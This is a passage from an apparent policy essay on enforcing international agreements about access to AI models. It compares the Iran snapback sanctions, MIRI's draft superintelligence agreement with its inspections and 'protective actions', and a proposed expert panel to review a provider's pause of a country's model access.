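The loss of the appeals body therefore returned part of the decision to individual governments. An AI tribunal would face the same danger, and the provider would have the strongest motive to disable it after an unwelcome ruling. The founders could appoint judges for long, overlapping terms and let each stay until a successor was appointed, so blocking an appointment would leave the old judge in place.

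### Automatic suspension: snapback against Iran

*Snapback* is a rule that restores earlier penalties unless a body votes to keep them lifted. The best-known example is in Security Council resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and ended earlier United Nations sanctions.

The UN Security Council normally needs nine of its fifteen votes to impose sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. The Western governments negotiating with Iran feared that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto new sanctions. The deal therefore let any participant complain of "significant non-performance", after which the Council had to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If the resolution didn't pass within 30 days, the old sanctions returned, so a single veto could restore them.

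A Russian veto could not prevent the sanctions from returning, because Russia would be voting for the resolution to keep them lifted. The United States, Britain or France could each bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution. If nobody proposed one, the rule required the Security Council's president to submit it.

The United States first tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after it had left the deal. No Council member could veto snapback, so the dispute was over whether the United States was still entitled to complain. It argued that it was, because the resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disagreed, the Council's president took no action, and most governments continued to treat the sanctions as lifted. The United States later withdrew its claim.

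Britain, France and Germany had a stronger claim when they complained on 28 August 2025, because they had stayed in the deal. Iran had far exceeded its limits on enriched uranium. The three governments offered to delay the sanctions by up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. They could not wait much longer because the snapback rule was due to expire on 18 October.

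On 19 September the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got only four votes, so it failed without a veto. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deadline by six months also got four votes. The sanctions returned at 00:00 GMT on 28 September.

Iran, Russia and China reject the return of United Nations sanctions. They argue that the three European governments skipped the deal's dispute procedure and had broken the deal themselves, partly by keeping sanctions they were due to lift in 2023. The Europeans reply that they started the dispute procedure in January 2020 and kept those sanctions because Iran was already in breach. On 18 October 2025, Iran, Russia and China declared that resolution 2231 had expired. The EU and the United States treat the old United Nations sanctions as binding, and the EU has restored its own.

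The rule therefore produced a decision on time, but it could not make Russia and China carry it out. It also cannot be used again. The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2026, but any new sanctions would have to go through the normal procedure, in which Russia and China have vetoes.

An AI coalition would find enforcement easier if one provider hosted the model, because it would not need Russia or China to switch anything off. Abuse would be a bigger worry. If any provider could start the countdown and then veto continued access, Maravia would be almost as exposed as if that provider could cut it off alone, except that it would have 30 days' warning. The rules could at least bar complaints from a provider that had stopped supplying its own share of the benefits, which would settle the question the United States raised in 2020.

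### The superintelligence agreement drafted by MIRI

The main benefit of the agreement that Scher and his colleagues at MIRI have drafted is permission to own and use AI chips under supervision, which countries outside the agreement would not have. An Executive Council governs the agreement. At first its only members are the United States and China, though they could add others. The Council decides by consensus, and either member can veto decisions by the technical body that does the daily work.

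A member that suspects another of cheating first asks it for an explanation. The accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer. If the answer does not settle the matter, the accuser can take the dispute to the Council and ask for a surprise inspection. If both Council members approve, the accused has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. The Council then decides whether there was a violation. It can recommend milder measures such as sanctions, as well as what the draft calls "protective actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres.

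These deadlines are short by the standards of arms control. The matching deadline for an answer under the chemical weapons treaty is ten days. But the draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a limit that the 10,000-chip cluster described earlier would reach in about three days. A large hidden cluster could finish a banned run before its government's answer was due. The Council also has no deadline for its own ruling.

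MIRI relies on monitoring to make such a cluster unlikely. The draft allows no more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside supervised sites, and 16 chips would need about five years to reach the limit. At supervised sites, the technical body can require owners to switch their chips off whenever it cannot verify what the chips are doing, which stops the benefit without anyone having to prove a breach.

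The consensus rule would protect Maravia fairly well against abuse. If the United States and China would each support a false accusation one time in five, for unrelated reasons, both would do so only one time in 25. But if Maravia were an American ally, the United States could block a true finding. The rule fails completely when the accused is the United States or China, the two countries most able to break out, because each could veto an inspection of its own sites and any finding against itself.

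The draft offers a dangerous way out of this deadlock by letting any member with credible evidence of a forbidden project take protective actions before the Council rules. The member must try milder measures first unless time is short, explain publicly what it is attacking and why, and stop once the threat has gone. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but a Council member that attacked could veto a finding against itself. Between the two great powers, the decision therefore falls to whichever government is willing to act alone. MIRI accepts this because, given the risk of extinction, it considers a missed violation much worse than a mistaken attack. A government that doubts that risk would have little reason to do the same.

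Under the twelve-month exit rule, a member cannot escape a ruling by leaving, because it must help dismantle its large chip clusters within the year even if nobody has found that it cheated. By contrast, the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave after three months' notice and does not require it to return what it gained as a member. Because MIRI also worries that a country could join, build a chip industry and then leave, the draft lets the Council limit chip production and controls chipmaking machines more tightly than chips.

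The exit rule is credible for Maravia because the coalition could block its replacement chips. But the United States or China could refuse to dismantle anything, and the only remedy would be the other country's threat of sanctions or force. The year's notice would then mainly give that other country time to prepare.

MIRI handles urgent rule changes in a more promising way. The head of the technical body can lower the limit on training immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

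### A short pause that a panel must confirm

The same principle could apply to the benefits themselves. Suppose the provider can pause Maravia's access for up to 14 days if it suspects a serious breach. A standing panel of five experts, none from the provider or Maravia, hears both sides. If a majority confirms the breach, the agreed suspension begins. Otherwise, access resumes on the fifteenth day.

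With a one-in-ten yearly chance of an undeserved, permanent cut-off, Maravia's benefits were worth 5.3 and the deterrence threshold was 10.9. Suppose the panel rejects nine in ten of those cut-offs but also fails to confirm one in ten real breaches, and the project continues in those cases. The benefits are then worth about 9.1, and the threshold rises to about 22. If the panel confirmed only half of real breaches, the threshold would still be about 14. In this example, letting the provider decide alone deters more only if the panel would confirm fewer than about a fifth of real breaches.

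The panel helps almost entirely by reassuring recipients that they won't be cut off undeservedly. It could only hinder a provider that never made undeserved cut-offs. After June 2026, the United States would find it hard to persuade recipients that it was such a provider.

The agreement could limit the provider to two pauses a year, as with the week-long freezes described earlier. It could also require new evidence for the second pause and make the provider pay compensation whenever the panel rejected a pause. The payment would have to be small enough that the provider would still act on an honest suspicion.

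The panel also has to keep working when one side wants to block it. Maravia's friends gain by leaving seats empty if access resumes whenever the panel fails to decide, and the provider gains by doing so if access stays off. An outsider should therefore fill vacancies after a short deadline. This could be the secretary-general of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, who already helps to appoint arbitrators when the parties to a dispute cannot agree.

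Evidence may be a harder problem. The provider might know about a hidden data centre only from a spy or an intercepted message, and refuse to show the panel anything that could expose the source. Panel members could view secret material under strict rules, but Maravia would object to losing its benefits over evidence it could not see or answer. One compromise would let secret evidence justify a surprise inspection during the pause, but allow a longer suspension only on the basis of what the inspectors found.

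The panel cannot switch the model back on if the provider ignores its ruling. It could, as the WTO does, authorise the injured party to suspend its own commitments. Maravia might begin by reopening a sealed data centre or resuming a paused research programme. That would worry the provider only if Maravia had kept something it could restart. Money in escrow would be safer, because it would compensate Maravia while keeping its AI restrictions in place.

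If this design had applied in June 2026, the pause would have expired on 26 June, the day Lutnick allowed the partial return of Mythos 5. To keep Fable 5 offline longer, officials would have had to present evidence to a panel outside the government and persuade it that the Amazon technique posed a serious danger. They might have succeeded, since a panel could reasonably have wanted more time to test a model that had been public for only three days.

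Congress would also have to limit the commerce secretary's power to restrict access for countries in the agreement, because otherwise a treaty panel could not overrule him. The limit would have to cover restrictions based on safety flaws as well as those based on breaches, since a Maravian hospital loses the same service whichever reason an official gives. But a government is unlikely to keep supplying a model that it believes is helping attackers break into its own power grid. Congress could allow a longer pause for such a flaw if the pause applied equally to American users, so that officials could not use it to pressure Maravia without also cutting off Americans.
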